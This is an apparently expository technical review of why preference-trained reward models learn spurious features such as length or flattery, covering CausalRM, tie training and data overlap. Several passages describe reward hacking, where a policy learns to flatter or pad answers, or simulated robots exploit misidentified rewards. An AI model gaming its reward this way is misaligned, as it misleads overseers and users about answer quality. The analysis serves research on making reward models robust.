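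In the normal example, the penalty pushes the reward model away from the perfect score c. Under c, answers with s = 1 average 0.5 and answers with s = −1 average −0.5, so the distributions differ and the penalty is positive. Among linear combinations of c and s, only multiples of c − 0.5s have zero penalty. If biased labels have taught a reward model the score c + 0.5s, gradually strengthening the penalty would move the score towards c − 0.5s, passing near c on the way. A moderate penalty could therefore help a great deal, but the penalty doesn't identify c as the place to stop.

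The paper also tests a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected answers. This works well if the label captures everything that makes an answer good. For example, if each pair has one right and one wrong answer and only correctness counts, every chosen answer deserves the same score, so the ideal reward model incurs no penalty. But if quality varies by degree and the annotator always picks the answer with the higher c, the correlation between c and s among the chosen answers is 0.43, down from 0.50, so the ideal reward model is still penalized.

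### What CausalRM's training enforces

CausalRM does not require the developer to name a spurious feature. Yang and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it is hard to anticipate everything a policy might exploit. The method adds a few small components to an ordinary reward model, whose language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h. An encoder maps h to two shorter lists, z^c with 128 numbers and z^nc with 512. Three further components use them:

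- The reward head computes the score from z^c alone.
- The reconstruction decoder tries to recover h from z^c and z^nc together, so that the encoder cannot simply discard information.
- The adversarial head tries to predict from z^nc which answer the annotator preferred.

Between z^nc and the adversarial head sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes the numbers forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the training signal on its way back. The adversarial head therefore learns to predict preferences as well as it can, while the encoder learns to make z^nc useless for the purpose. Apart from the adversarial head, the whole system minimises

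preference loss + a × KL(z^c) + b × KL(z^nc) + d × reconstruction error − e × adversary's loss.

Each KL term measures how far a list departs from standard normal noise, which limits how much information about the answer the list can hold. Yang and colleagues set a, b and d to 0.001 and e to 0.05.

The design prevents the reward head from reading z^nc, but it does not guarantee that the encoder puts length there. If the encoder puts length in z^c instead, the reward head can use it.

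CausalRM's adversarial head may even push the spurious feature s into z^c, because it removes information about preferences from z^nc, including any spurious feature that correlates with them. In the normal example with p = 0.5, the answer with the larger s is the better one in two out of three pairs. The adversarial head could therefore predict preferences from z^nc if it contained s, so training penalises the encoder for putting s there. The decoder still needs s to reconstruct h, and the only other place for it is z^c. An adversarial head that predicted length from z^c would enforce independence between score and length, but training it would require length data.

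The KL term on z^c helps by discouraging the encoder from keeping information there that does not improve preference predictions. If the reward model observes c perfectly and labels follow c, s adds nothing to the predictions, so training favors dropping it. But if the reward model observes c imperfectly, s improves the predictions, so training favors keeping it.

This argument concerns what the objective rewards, and training may behave better in practice. Yang and colleagues found that removing the adversarial head made average scores vary more with length. However, their test compares the average scores of chosen answers grouped by length, so it measures the association between length and score. The score c would do badly on this test, and c − 0.5s would pass it perfectly. A later section discusses identifiability, including whether any data could force the causal features into z^c.

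### Flattery

Annotators sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them. Flattery then causes the label without improving the answer, so whether it counts as spurious depends on whether the target is the label or the answer's quality.

Yang and colleagues describe spurious features in two ways. Their abstract calls them "not causally related to human labels", while their account of the causal graph says they do not causally influence the true reward. Flattery, which influences human labels but not the true reward, is spurious only under the second description.

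Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but act as if correctness were worth 1 point and flattery 2. They then prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct answer without flattery 73% of the time. With enough labels, a reward model learns the score correctness + 2 × flattery. If the target is the label, this reward model has no flaw, because both features cause the label and it weighs them exactly as the annotators do. If the target is the true reward, the reward model can be hacked, because a wrong answer with flattery scores higher than a correct one without it. A policy trained on this reward model would learn to flatter in either case.

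The true reward is the better target, because a definition based on labels would count this policy as acceptable. Several other papers use the true reward or something close to it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes shortcuts as features that correlate with preference labels but don't reflect the intended objectives. The graph in *Beyond Reward Hacking* has separate variables for the true reward and the label, and represents biased annotators with an arrow directly from the spurious feature to the label. A footnote defines "true" as what the user believes to be true, so somebody still has to decide what counts as quality.

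The choice of target also affects which methods can help. CausalRM learns z^c by predicting labels, so it is likely to treat flattery as causal when flattery sways the annotators. The MMD penalty acts on any feature the developer names, whether or not that feature causes the label. It can therefore reduce the reward for flattery even when annotators favour it, but the reward model then predicts their labels less well.

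Neither paper's flattery experiment tests this case. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in an existing dataset. *Beyond Reward Hacking* did the same with "Yes, you are right." Both phrases were added after the annotators had labeled the answers, so they could not have influenced the labels. They are therefore spurious whichever target one picks.

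This order of events also determines which independence condition to use. When the label determines the phrase, a score that ignores the phrase is independent of it among the chosen answers and among the rejected answers, but not in the two groups combined. This fits the result in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, where the conditional penalty reduced the use of the phrase far more than the unconditional one.

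The second phrase, "Yes, you are right", is true wherever it appears, because the user suggests a correct answer in every prompt of that experiment. A designer might reasonably want a reward model to score a true confirmation highly when the user is unsure. A clearer test of flattery would include users who are wrong.

Flattery may also be hard to isolate inside a reward model. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations for long and short versions of correct answers and took the average difference as a "length direction". Removing it reduced the effect of length. They list sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among the biases that are hard to remove with a single direction, and suggest that such biases depend on context and are entangled with other features. The definition assumes that s can change while c stays fixed, which may be difficult to arrange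 for flattery.

### Completeness

A longer answer can be better because it covers more, in which case length affects the true reward through completeness. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on what else is allowed to change with it.

Veitch and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a very enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed product review that other customers find more helpful. Enthusiasm is supposed to be irrelevant to helpfulness, but it affects the level of detail, which is relevant. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to enthusiasm must also ignore the detail, because the detail would have been different if the customer had been less enthusiastic. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance can exclude information that would be useful in every setting where the predictor might operate.

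Changing the causal structure of the normal example shows how invariance can do harm. Suppose that s now causes c, so that c = 0.5s + e, where e is the part of quality that does not come from length. The data look exactly as before, but raising s now raises c too. The score c − 0.5s stays the same because it equals e. This score failed the invariance test when s and c had a common cause, but it passes here, and the perfect score c fails. An invariant reward model would again misrank one pair in six, because it does not reward the completeness that length brings.

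Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, uses an equation of this form in a debate about fairness, where the feature that should not matter is a protected attribute such as race. He shows that independence yields invariance only under the strong assumption that each individual keeps the same e whatever the value of s. If an individual could have a different e for each value of s, c − 0.5s would no longer be invariant, but the data would look the same and no experiment could detect the difference. Whether a score counts as invariant can therefore depend on an untestable assumption about the causal structure.

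One solution is to define the spurious feature more narrowly, as words that add no content. Completeness then belongs to c, and the relevant edit is padding. Fein and colleagues chose maths answers because they can grow or shrink while remaining correct. The approach is harder to apply to a travel plan or a history essay, where cutting three-quarters of the words would also remove content. Reber and colleagues note that the wording of a rewriting instruction determines which attribute the rewrite changes. A reward model could rightly change its score when an answer is rewritten under the instruction "make this longer", but not when the instruction is "say the same thing in more words".

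Fawkes and Evans give another reason to prefer narrow edits. They prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the spurious feature does not influence. If the feature influences every variable, only a constant score is invariant. Removing a stock phrase from the start of an answer leaves the rest intact, so many useful scores are invariant to it. A general change in length can alter nearly every sentence, which can leave little for an invariant score to use.

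Another approach separates features by their relation to the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume that each answer combines the intention behind the prompt with artifacts independent of the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer and use its error to adjust how strongly the reward model learns from each pair.

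Length does not fit the assumption well, because a user who asks for a detailed explanation needs a longer answer than one who asks for a date. Relevance to the prompt also differs from quality. The decoder's error distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones no better than chance, and Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error provides a signal the labels lack. They also had to switch the adjustment off for some pairs, because a refusal to help with a harmful request can look off-topic even when it is the better answer.

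### Where the definition and hackability disagree

A reward model can be invariant to every spurious feature and still form a hackable pair with the true reward, meaning that the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This happens when the reward model leaves out something that matters. Suppose the true reward is accuracy plus completeness, and the reward model measures only accuracy, which is not a spurious feature. One policy answers the whole question, with an accuracy of 0.8 and a completeness of 1. Another answers only the part it is sure of, with an accuracy of 1 and a completeness of 0. The second policy gets a higher score from the reward model, 1 against 0.8, but a lower true reward, 1 against 1.8.

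The household robot's reward function, which counts only the attic, has the same fault. Cleaning any of the three rooms causes true reward, so the proxy has no spurious features, but it is still hackable. The remedy is to add the two missing rooms, so a developer who only looked for features to remove would miss it.

The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a reward model's score is correctness + 0.2 × length, with length in hundreds of words, but the system forces every answer to be exactly 300 words long. Every answer then gets 0.6 points for length, so the score ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and the pair is unhackable on this set of policies. By the spurious-feature definition, the reward model is still open to hacking through length, because padding a wrong answer to 1,000 words would raise its score above that of a right answer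 of 300. If the developer removed the limit, the pair would become hackable without any change to the reward model.

One could avoid this second disagreement by counting only edits that produce answers an available policy can give. The definition would then predict behaviour under the current limits more accurately, but it would no longer reveal faults that would affect behaviour only if those limits changed. A developer who plans to reuse a reward model with other policies has good reason to keep the broader definition.

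## Why preference training learns spurious features even from unlimited data

A reward model can learn to reward a spurious feature even when the labels do not depend on it. Tien, He and colleagues gave an early demonstration with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They computed the labels from a known true reward and trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons. The models predicted 93% to 98% of unseen labels correctly. Robots optimised against these models reached a target 10% of the time, compared with 83% for robots trained on the true reward. The success rates were 60% and 99% for feeding a person, and 1% and 97% for scratching an itch.

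In most training examples of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon forward therefore correlated with moving it closer, and the reward model learned to reward forward movement. As a result, the robot carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the true reward did not depend on the angles or speeds of the robot's joints. Tien and colleagues greatly improved the robot's performance by removing these features from the reward model's input.

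These experiments used a fixed amount of data, so they don't show whether more comparisons would have fixed the problem. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves a theorem about unlimited data.

### Two channels

The theorem concerns log-linear policies, which give each answer a probability proportional to e^(θ·φ), where φ lists the answer's features and θ lists one weight per feature. Let w be the change in the weights from the base policy, and let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(β w·Δφ). A reward model that scores answers by w·φ has the same loss with β = 1, so the analysis applies to both.

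Moya and colleagues assume that β w·Δφ is usually much smaller than 1 in size, which they call the local regime. For small z, −log σ(z) is close to log 2 − z/2 + z²/8. Averaging over unlimited pairs gives

average loss ≈ log 2 − (β/2) w·m + (β²/8) wᵀSw,

where m is the mean of Δφ and S is its second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every two feature differences. The loss is lowest at

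w = (2/β) S⁻¹ m.

The number of comparisons does not appear in this formula. More data from the same source improves the estimates of m and S but does not change their true values, so any spurious weight in the solution remains.

Moya and colleagues split the spurious weight into two parts. One comes from a mean difference, such as winners being longer than losers on average. The other, which they call leakage, comes from correlation between spurious and causal differences. Their theorem assumes that S is positive definite, meaning that no combination of the features is the same for both answers in every pair. If either the mean difference or the correlation is present, the best weights generically include a nonzero spurious weight.

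Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Let β be 1, let both features have a second moment of 1, and call their cross moment ρ. The formula becomes

weight on length = 2 × (m_length − ρ × m_quality) / (1 − ρ²),

and the weight on quality follows by swapping the two means.

| ρ | Mean difference in quality | Mean difference in length | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
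|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.27 |

In the table, correlation with quality pushes a feature's weight down, whereas the word "leakage" suggests that the feature picks up some of quality's positive weight. If longer answers tend to be better, yet winners are not longer than losers on average, then length must count against an answer of a given quality, and the model learns to penalise it. When ρ is 0.5 and winners are 0.25 longer, the two channels cancel and length gets no weight. Raising the mean length difference by another 0.10 gives length a weight of 0.27.

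### Correct labels make the channels cancel

The cancelling case is the one that correct labels produce. Let x be the difference in features between answers A and B, and suppose annotators prefer A with probability σ(w*·x), where w* gives length no weight. With β = 1, the slope of the average loss at weights w is the average of

(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) x.

This is zero at w = w*. If S has full rank, the loss is strictly convex, so w* is its only minimum. Maximum likelihood on unlimited Bradley–Terry labels therefore recovers w*, including its zero weight on length, however strongly length correlates with quality. For small weights, such labels give m ≈ ½Sw*. If w* = (1, 0), then m ≈ (0.5, 0.25), as in the table's cancelling case.

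In the two-feature approximation, the channels cancel exactly if the labels depend only on quality and the average length difference is proportional to the quality difference, even if the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If length rises nonlinearly with quality, the approximation can show a spurious weight that the exact optimum does not have.

The theorem is consistent with this fact because it holds only "generically". It excludes a set of problems with measure zero, which a random choice of m and S would almost never hit, and the problems where the channels cancel are in that set. But when annotators judge only quality, their judgements make m depend on S in exactly the way that cancels the channels. Moya and colleagues note that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry annotators. Without that requirement, m can take any value, and the channels cancel only by coincidence.

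The additional 0.10 could come from annotators who favour length. The paper formally assumes that changing only a spurious feature leaves human preferences unchanged, but it also gives annotators who prefer longer answers as an example, and in one of its simulations the annotators reward the spurious features.

Even with unbiased annotators, preference training learns spurious features when the causal inputs measure quality imperfectly. In the paper's neural-network experiment, labels depend on a hidden quality. The network receives ten causal inputs, each equal to that quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. It also receives a spurious input that rises six times as steeply with quality and has noise with a standard deviation of only 0.15. The best predictor of the labels would rely mostly on the spurious input, because it measures quality much more precisely than the causal inputs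 do.

The full-rank condition can fail too. In an example with five items, Moya and colleagues train a reward model on comparisons in which one causal feature and the spurious feature always change together. No amount of such data can separate their weights. The true weight on the causal feature is 0.1, and gradient descent starting from zero weights would split it evenly, giving each feature 0.05. The two-channel theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that S is positive definite.

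### Answers from too few generators

Developers can also create a spurious difference by the way they build preference pairs. Some take every winner from a large model and every loser from a smaller one in the same family, which saves the cost of a judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove that this makes style predict the label. Suppose someone guesses the winner from a single feature, such as bullet points, and tosses a coin when both answers have it or neither does. The guess is right with probability

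½ + ½ × |p_large − p_small|,

where the two p's are the shares of each model's answers that have the feature. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time, regardless of the number of prompts.

If the large model uses bullet points more often in maths answers and less often in coding answers, the two gaps can cancel in the average across the dataset. A policy that can distinguish maths from code can still exploit bullet points in each.

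With a larger pool of generators, a model that often uses bullet points sometimes supplies the winner and sometimes the loser. Curci and colleagues prove that the guess becomes no better than chance if winners are selected only on intended features and these do not correlate with the style. The lack of correlation matters because, in one case in the two-feature table, length received a weight of −0.67 due to its correlation with quality, even though winners and losers had the same average length.

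Curci and colleagues tested the effect on OLMo2-1B-SFT, a language model with about a billion parameters. Training on answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points. Training on datasets built from a single pair of answer-generating models lowered the average by 0.14 points. This comparison changes both the number of answer-generating models and the use of a judge. However, they report that adding more answer-generating models without a judge recovered part of the benefit for most of the models they trained.

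### Stopping before the optimum

Stopping training early can leave spurious weight in a reward model even if the optimum has none. At w = 0, the gradient of the loss is −(β/2)m, so the first step of gradient descent follows m and does not depend on correlations. In the cancelling example, where m is (0.5, 0.25), this step gives length half as much weight as quality, and later steps remove the weight on length slowly.

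The table follows gradient descent on the approximate loss in that example, with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 44 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

One of the simulations by Moya and colleagues has the same pattern. The annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model and used only causal features, which correlated with the spurious ones. The spurious weights overshot the predicted optimum, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this gap to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation. But the same rise and fall occurs in the small example entirely within the approximation, so the run may also have ended before the spurious weights finished falling.

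Strong correlation makes the correction much slower. Gradient descent quickly learns the sum of the two weights, then separates them at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Separating them takes about 50 times as many steps at a correlation of 0.99 as at 0.5. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect to early stopping. Adding 0.125 × |w|² to the loss in the cancelling example gives weights of 0.47 on quality and 0.13 on length, even with unlimited correct labels.

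### When the correlation changes at deployment

Spurious weight on length doesn't harm preference predictions as long as length keeps the same relation to quality. In the example with weights of 0.87 and 0.27, the winner scores 0.53 higher than the loser on average in training. If winners become shorter than losers by as much as they used to be longer, this lead falls to 0.34. If winners and losers have the same average length, the lead is 0.43, but random differences in length still add noise to the scores.

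Moya and colleagues express this as a change in the average of log σ(β w·Δφ), which measures how well the model predicts preferences. If the causal means stay the same, the change is approximately

(β/2) × spurious weights · (change in mean spurious differences).

In the example, the reversal costs about 0.09. A change in the other direction would improve the predictions.

They then bound the model's shortfall against the weights that would predict deployment preferences best. The bound has a shift term, which remains with unlimited training data, and an estimation term that shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. The estimation term depends on

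2β√(2(d + log(1/δ))/n),

plus a contribution from regularisation, where d is the number of features and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ten features, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, this expression is 0.10 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.01 for a million. The proof also assumes bounded features and weights, small score differences, and a limit on how much more steeply the loss can curve at deployment than in training.

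The shift term measures more than spurious reliance, because the best weights at deployment may also use length. If both the mean of length and its correlation with quality reverse completely in the example, the best deployment weights are 0.87 on quality and −0.27 on length. A model that ignored length would therefore have a positive shortfall by this definition.

The experiments show failures that more data of the same kind does not fix. In the neural-network test, accuracy with reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, because the spurious input was precise. A linear test is harder to explain, since accuracy levelled off just below chance with up to 50,000 pairs even though the listed rule for generating labels uses only causal features. The run capped the length of the weight vector, which can leave some weight on spurious features, but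 with centred Gaussian features a cap alone would not push accuracy below chance.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data: pairs of answers with equal true reward but different spurious features. The developer picks the winner of each tie at random and leaves the loss function unchanged. If z is the difference in score between the two answers, the expected loss on a tie is

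−½[log σ(z) + log σ(−z)] ≈ log 2 + z²/8,

which is lowest when the scores are equal. In an exact tie, only spurious features can make the scores differ, so training reduces the spurious weights and puts no direct pressure on the causal ones.

Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the data and v the second moment of the length difference in the ties. In the two-feature example, the weight on length becomes

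2 × (m_length − ρ × m_quality) / (1 − ρ² + v(1 − α)/α).

Ties increase the denominator of this fraction without changing the numerator. With 30% ties and v = 1, the weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.17, while the weight on quality rises from 0.87 to 0.92. With v = 5, the weight on length falls to 0.07. A dataset of only ties would remove the spurious weight but contain no information about quality.

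The paper's theorem covers many features at once and needs a stability assumption, which is that adding ties does not increase the combined push towards spurious weights from mean differences and correlations. This always holds with a single spurious feature. With several, the theorem limits the total variation in score that spurious features cause, but an individual spurious weight can still grow.

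Suppose length and a confident tone each have a second moment of 1 and a cross moment of 0.9, and neither correlates with quality. If winners exceed losers by 0.5 in length and 0.45 in confidence, the model puts a weight of 1 on length and 0 on confidence. Now let half the data be ties that differ only in length, with v = 4. The weight on length falls to 0.05, but the weight on confidence rises to 0.86. The spurious features' mean squared contribution to score differences in the ordinary pairs falls from 1 to 0.81, which is consistent with the theorem. But if confidence later became a sign of bad answers, the model trained with ties would do worse than the original. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues saw a similar substitution when a length penalty made a language model overconfident. Ties that vary in many features at once reduce this risk.

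When the variance is equal in every spurious direction, the theorem also gives a formula that limits the size of the spurious weights. If the ties have five times the spurious variance of the ordinary pairs and make up 30% of the data, the spurious weights shrink to at most 32% of their original size. Linear simulations closely matched this formula. In the neural-network test, making 25% of the data ties raised accuracy from about 25% to 70% when the correlations were reversed.

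In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and other spurious attributes had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value in training. Moya and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the enlarged dataset. High-contrast ties randomly gave one hotel the best spurious attributes and the other the worst. In the remaining ties, the slightly better hotel also had slightly better spurious attributes.

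| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

In a separate set of runs, accuracy under reversed correlations rose by 11.4 percentage points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22.3 points when they made up half.

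The tie-trained model did better with reversed attributes than with unrelated ones, probably because hotels of similar value still have similar spurious attributes after reversal, so a small spurious weight seldom changes the choice. Unrelated attributes can differ greatly between two hotels of nearly equal value.

Ties helped in the hotel experiment under these training conditions, but the results do not show why the model relied on spurious features in the first place. The model saw the data only once, and the spurious attributes were almost perfectly correlated with value. Much of the reliance could therefore have arisen because the model was slow to separate correlated features, and longer training might eventually have removed it.

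### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect on a model that already scores its two answers equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October, develop rules for choosing the ties that will help most. They measure reliance by spurious energy,

E = w_sᵀ S_ss w_s,

where w_s holds the spurious weights and S_ss is the part of S for spurious features. This is the mean squared amount that spurious features contribute to score differences, before multiplication by β. In the two-feature example, it is 0.27², or 0.071.

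Suppose a developer adds one tie with spurious difference d to N ordinary pairs. Averaged over both possible labels, the tie lowers the energy by approximately

A = (β/2N) × tanh(β w_s·d / 2) × (∇E · K⁻¹d).

The tanh factor is the strength of the tie's push, which depends on how differently the current model scores the two answers. The last factor determines whether the push reduces the energy. It combines ∇E, the direction in which energy rises fastest, with K, the curvature of the loss in the spurious weights after the causal weights have readjusted. Some ties have a negative A and would increase the energy.

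In the two-feature example, K is about 0.19. With 10,000 ordinary pairs, a tie with a length difference of 1 lowers the energy by about 0.000019. A difference of 2 lowers it by 0.000074, nearly four times as much, because a larger difference both strengthens the push on the weight and moves the weight further per unit of push.

To first order, the effects of several ties add up, so the best k ties are the k with the largest A, but only while the ties have little total weight. Summing the individual effects of 1,000 ties with a length difference of 2 gives a drop in energy of 0.074, which is more than the 0.071 present. Solving for the weights again with the ties included gives a drop of only 0.041. Each tie shrinks the score difference on the others, so similar ties partly duplicate one another, and ranking by A does not account for this.

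Computing A also requires the spurious features and the curvature. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore offers a rule that is easier to compute, which is to choose the ties with the largest absolute difference in score under the current model. If the spurious differences in the ties follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is proportional to S_ss, this rule gives the greatest expected first-order reduction among rules that use only score differences.

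The ranking remained useful at realistic weights. When the experimenters added single ties to a log-linear model, A predicted the direction of change correctly 99.8% of the time, with a relative error of 4.2%. With larger sets, 100 ties chosen by the rule that takes less compute gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones.

They also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on hotels and on a task in which they inserted emojis into safe and unsafe answers. With 500 ties, the rule that favours large score differences reached 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations on hotels, against 74.6% for random selection. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. In both tasks, the experimenters could change spurious attributes without changing the better option's value. In natural data, a large score difference may mean that one answer really is better. In that case, the rule would favour pairs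 that had been wrongly marked as ties.

### Ties judged by appearance

Tie training requires someone to identify pairs of answers with equal true reward. If annotators judge by appearance, they will mark answers as tied when the answers look equally good, and such pairs cannot teach a model to disregard appearance.

Random labels can even increase the weight on a spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature in the two-feature example is appearance instead of length, with weights of 0.87 on quality and 0.27 on appearance. Suppose also that 30% of the data consists of pairs that look the same but differ in quality, and that the quality difference has a second moment of 1. If these pairs are labeled at random, quality does not predict their labels, so the weight on quality falls to 0.55 and the weight on appearance rises to 0.42.

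In an online discussion of tie training, one of the method's developers accepted that it cannot go beyond the best judgement available, but replied that careful judgement can still correct hasty judgement. If a careful reader finds two answers equally good but one would impress a hasty reader more, training on the pair as a tie reduces the weight on whatever impresses the hasty reader. It does not remove features that also mislead the careful reader.

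Ties can help even when they are not exact. Moya and colleagues simulated near-ties in which the causal features had a variance of 0.1 and the spurious ones a variance of 5. The spurious weights still fell sharply, and the causal weights moved closer to the values they would have had without any spurious features. They acknowledge that it is an open problem how much difference in quality a set of ties can contain before it stops helping.

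## What the data must contain to tell causal features from spurious ones

Suppose every right answer in a preference dataset has 400 words and every wrong answer has 100. One reward model gives 1 point for correctness, and another gives 1 point for having 400 words. Each answer in the data gets the same score from both models and from any weighted average of them. Their losses are therefore equal however many comparisons the dataset contains, so no training method can use the labels to choose between them. The models differ only on answers missing from the data, such as a 400-word wrong answer, which scores 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

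Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid-world tasks with this problem. In several, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

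As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose comparing the recordings whose ranking should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights. In a version of the task with lava, agents trained this way earned 17.7 on average, against 8.7 for ordinary preference training with the same number of comparisons, mainly because fewer runs learned the spurious goal. Each method had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. Their method chooses among existing recordings, so it can help only if some of them show the agent stopping away from the goal.

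### Overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out what a dataset needs if it is to predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared. They borrow the framework that statisticians use for drug trials, with the prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Their result needs four assumptions:

- The recorded label is the judgement that the annotator would give to that pair.
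- Who judges a pair is unrelated to which pair it is. This is called unconfoundedness.
- A limited set of features captures everything in the prompt and answers that affects the judgement.
- Every combination of these features, across the prompt and both answers, has some chance of appearing. This is called latent positivity, or overlap.

Under these assumptions, the share of annotators who prefer answer A in observed pairs with given features is the same as the share who would prefer it in any other pair with those features. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that share also determines the difference in reward between the two answers. The result is about what causes the label, so even perfect overlap would not show whether a feature that annotators like, such as flattery, makes an answer better.

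Full overlap is hard to achieve. With one yes-or-no feature for the prompt and ten for each of the two answers, there are 2 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ combinations, or about 2.1 million. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, has around 60,000 pairs.

A reward model needs fewer combinations of features in its data if the effects of the features add up. Suppose the data contain short right answers, long right answers and short wrong answers, but no long wrong ones. Comparing long right answers with short right ones gives the effect of length, and comparing short right answers with short wrong ones gives the effect of correctness. An additive reward model can then score a long wrong answer by adding the two effects. If readers dislike long wrong answers more than the two effects together predict, that score will be too high, and nothing in the data will reveal the error.

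Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt that effects usually add up in this way. The best length differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing, so the effect of conciseness depends on the prompt. Some combinations are also naturally rare, such as informal answers to questions about work, or answers that are both complete and short.

### When overlap is thin

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, which contains ratings of each answer's truthfulness and instruction-following, to test the effect of rare combinations. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, computed the labels from it, and trained reward models on the text alone. Each training set had 15,000 pairs of answers, and the sets varied in how the difference in truthfulness between the paired answers correlated with the difference in instruction-following. They tested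 each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on opposed pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

The second column of the table gives the expected share of opposed pairs in training, calculated from the paper's formula for normally distributed differences, ½ − arcsin(correlation)/π.

| Correlation in training | Opposed pairs in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, opposed pairs |
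|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Opposed pairs are harder even without a correlation, with accuracy 4.8 percentage points lower. Thin overlap accounts for the further fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. This fall would barely show on an ordinary test set, because accuracy at the training correlation drops by less than 2 points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset as it is.

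Both features are causal here, and the difficulty is learning how much each one counts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem that unlimited data would remove, since every combination occurs. Under the formula, a training set with a correlation of 0.9 needs about 52,000 pairs to contain as many opposed pairs as an uncorrelated set of 15,000. With a correlation of exactly 1, a training set of any size would contain no opposed pairs.

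### Who asks and who judges

Many developers collect preferences from users who write a prompt, read two answers and pick one, so the person who judges the answers also determines what they are about. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. Expertise is a confounder here because it influences both the answers and the judgements.

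Suppose, for example, that jargon adds 1 to an expert's reward and subtracts 1 from a layperson's, and that experts write 90% of the medical prompts. An answer with jargon then beats an otherwise equal one without it 68% of the time, and a reward model trained on these comparisons gives jargon a value of about +0.78 in medical answers. The right value for a layperson with a medical question is −1. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of +0.78 more precise but wouldn't move it toward −1.

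Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes the confounding, but the annotators still disagree. If half are experts and half are laypeople, their opposite preferences about jargon cancel and it gets a weight of zero, which suits neither group. Recording who made each judgement solves both problems, provided that overlap holds within each group of annotators. For example, some laypeople must judge medical answers.

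Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The first group had written ordinary requests, and the second had written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels, so that every pair has a label for each objective. The experimenters could therefore vary how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's objective. They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples and told all of them the objective:

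- The base model receives the objective as an extra input.
- The two-headed model computes one set of features from the text and has a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to predict the objective from those features, and training penalises features that make this possible.

The table gives accuracy on mismatched examples, such as a harmlessness judgement on an ordinary request.

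| Training examples that match | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
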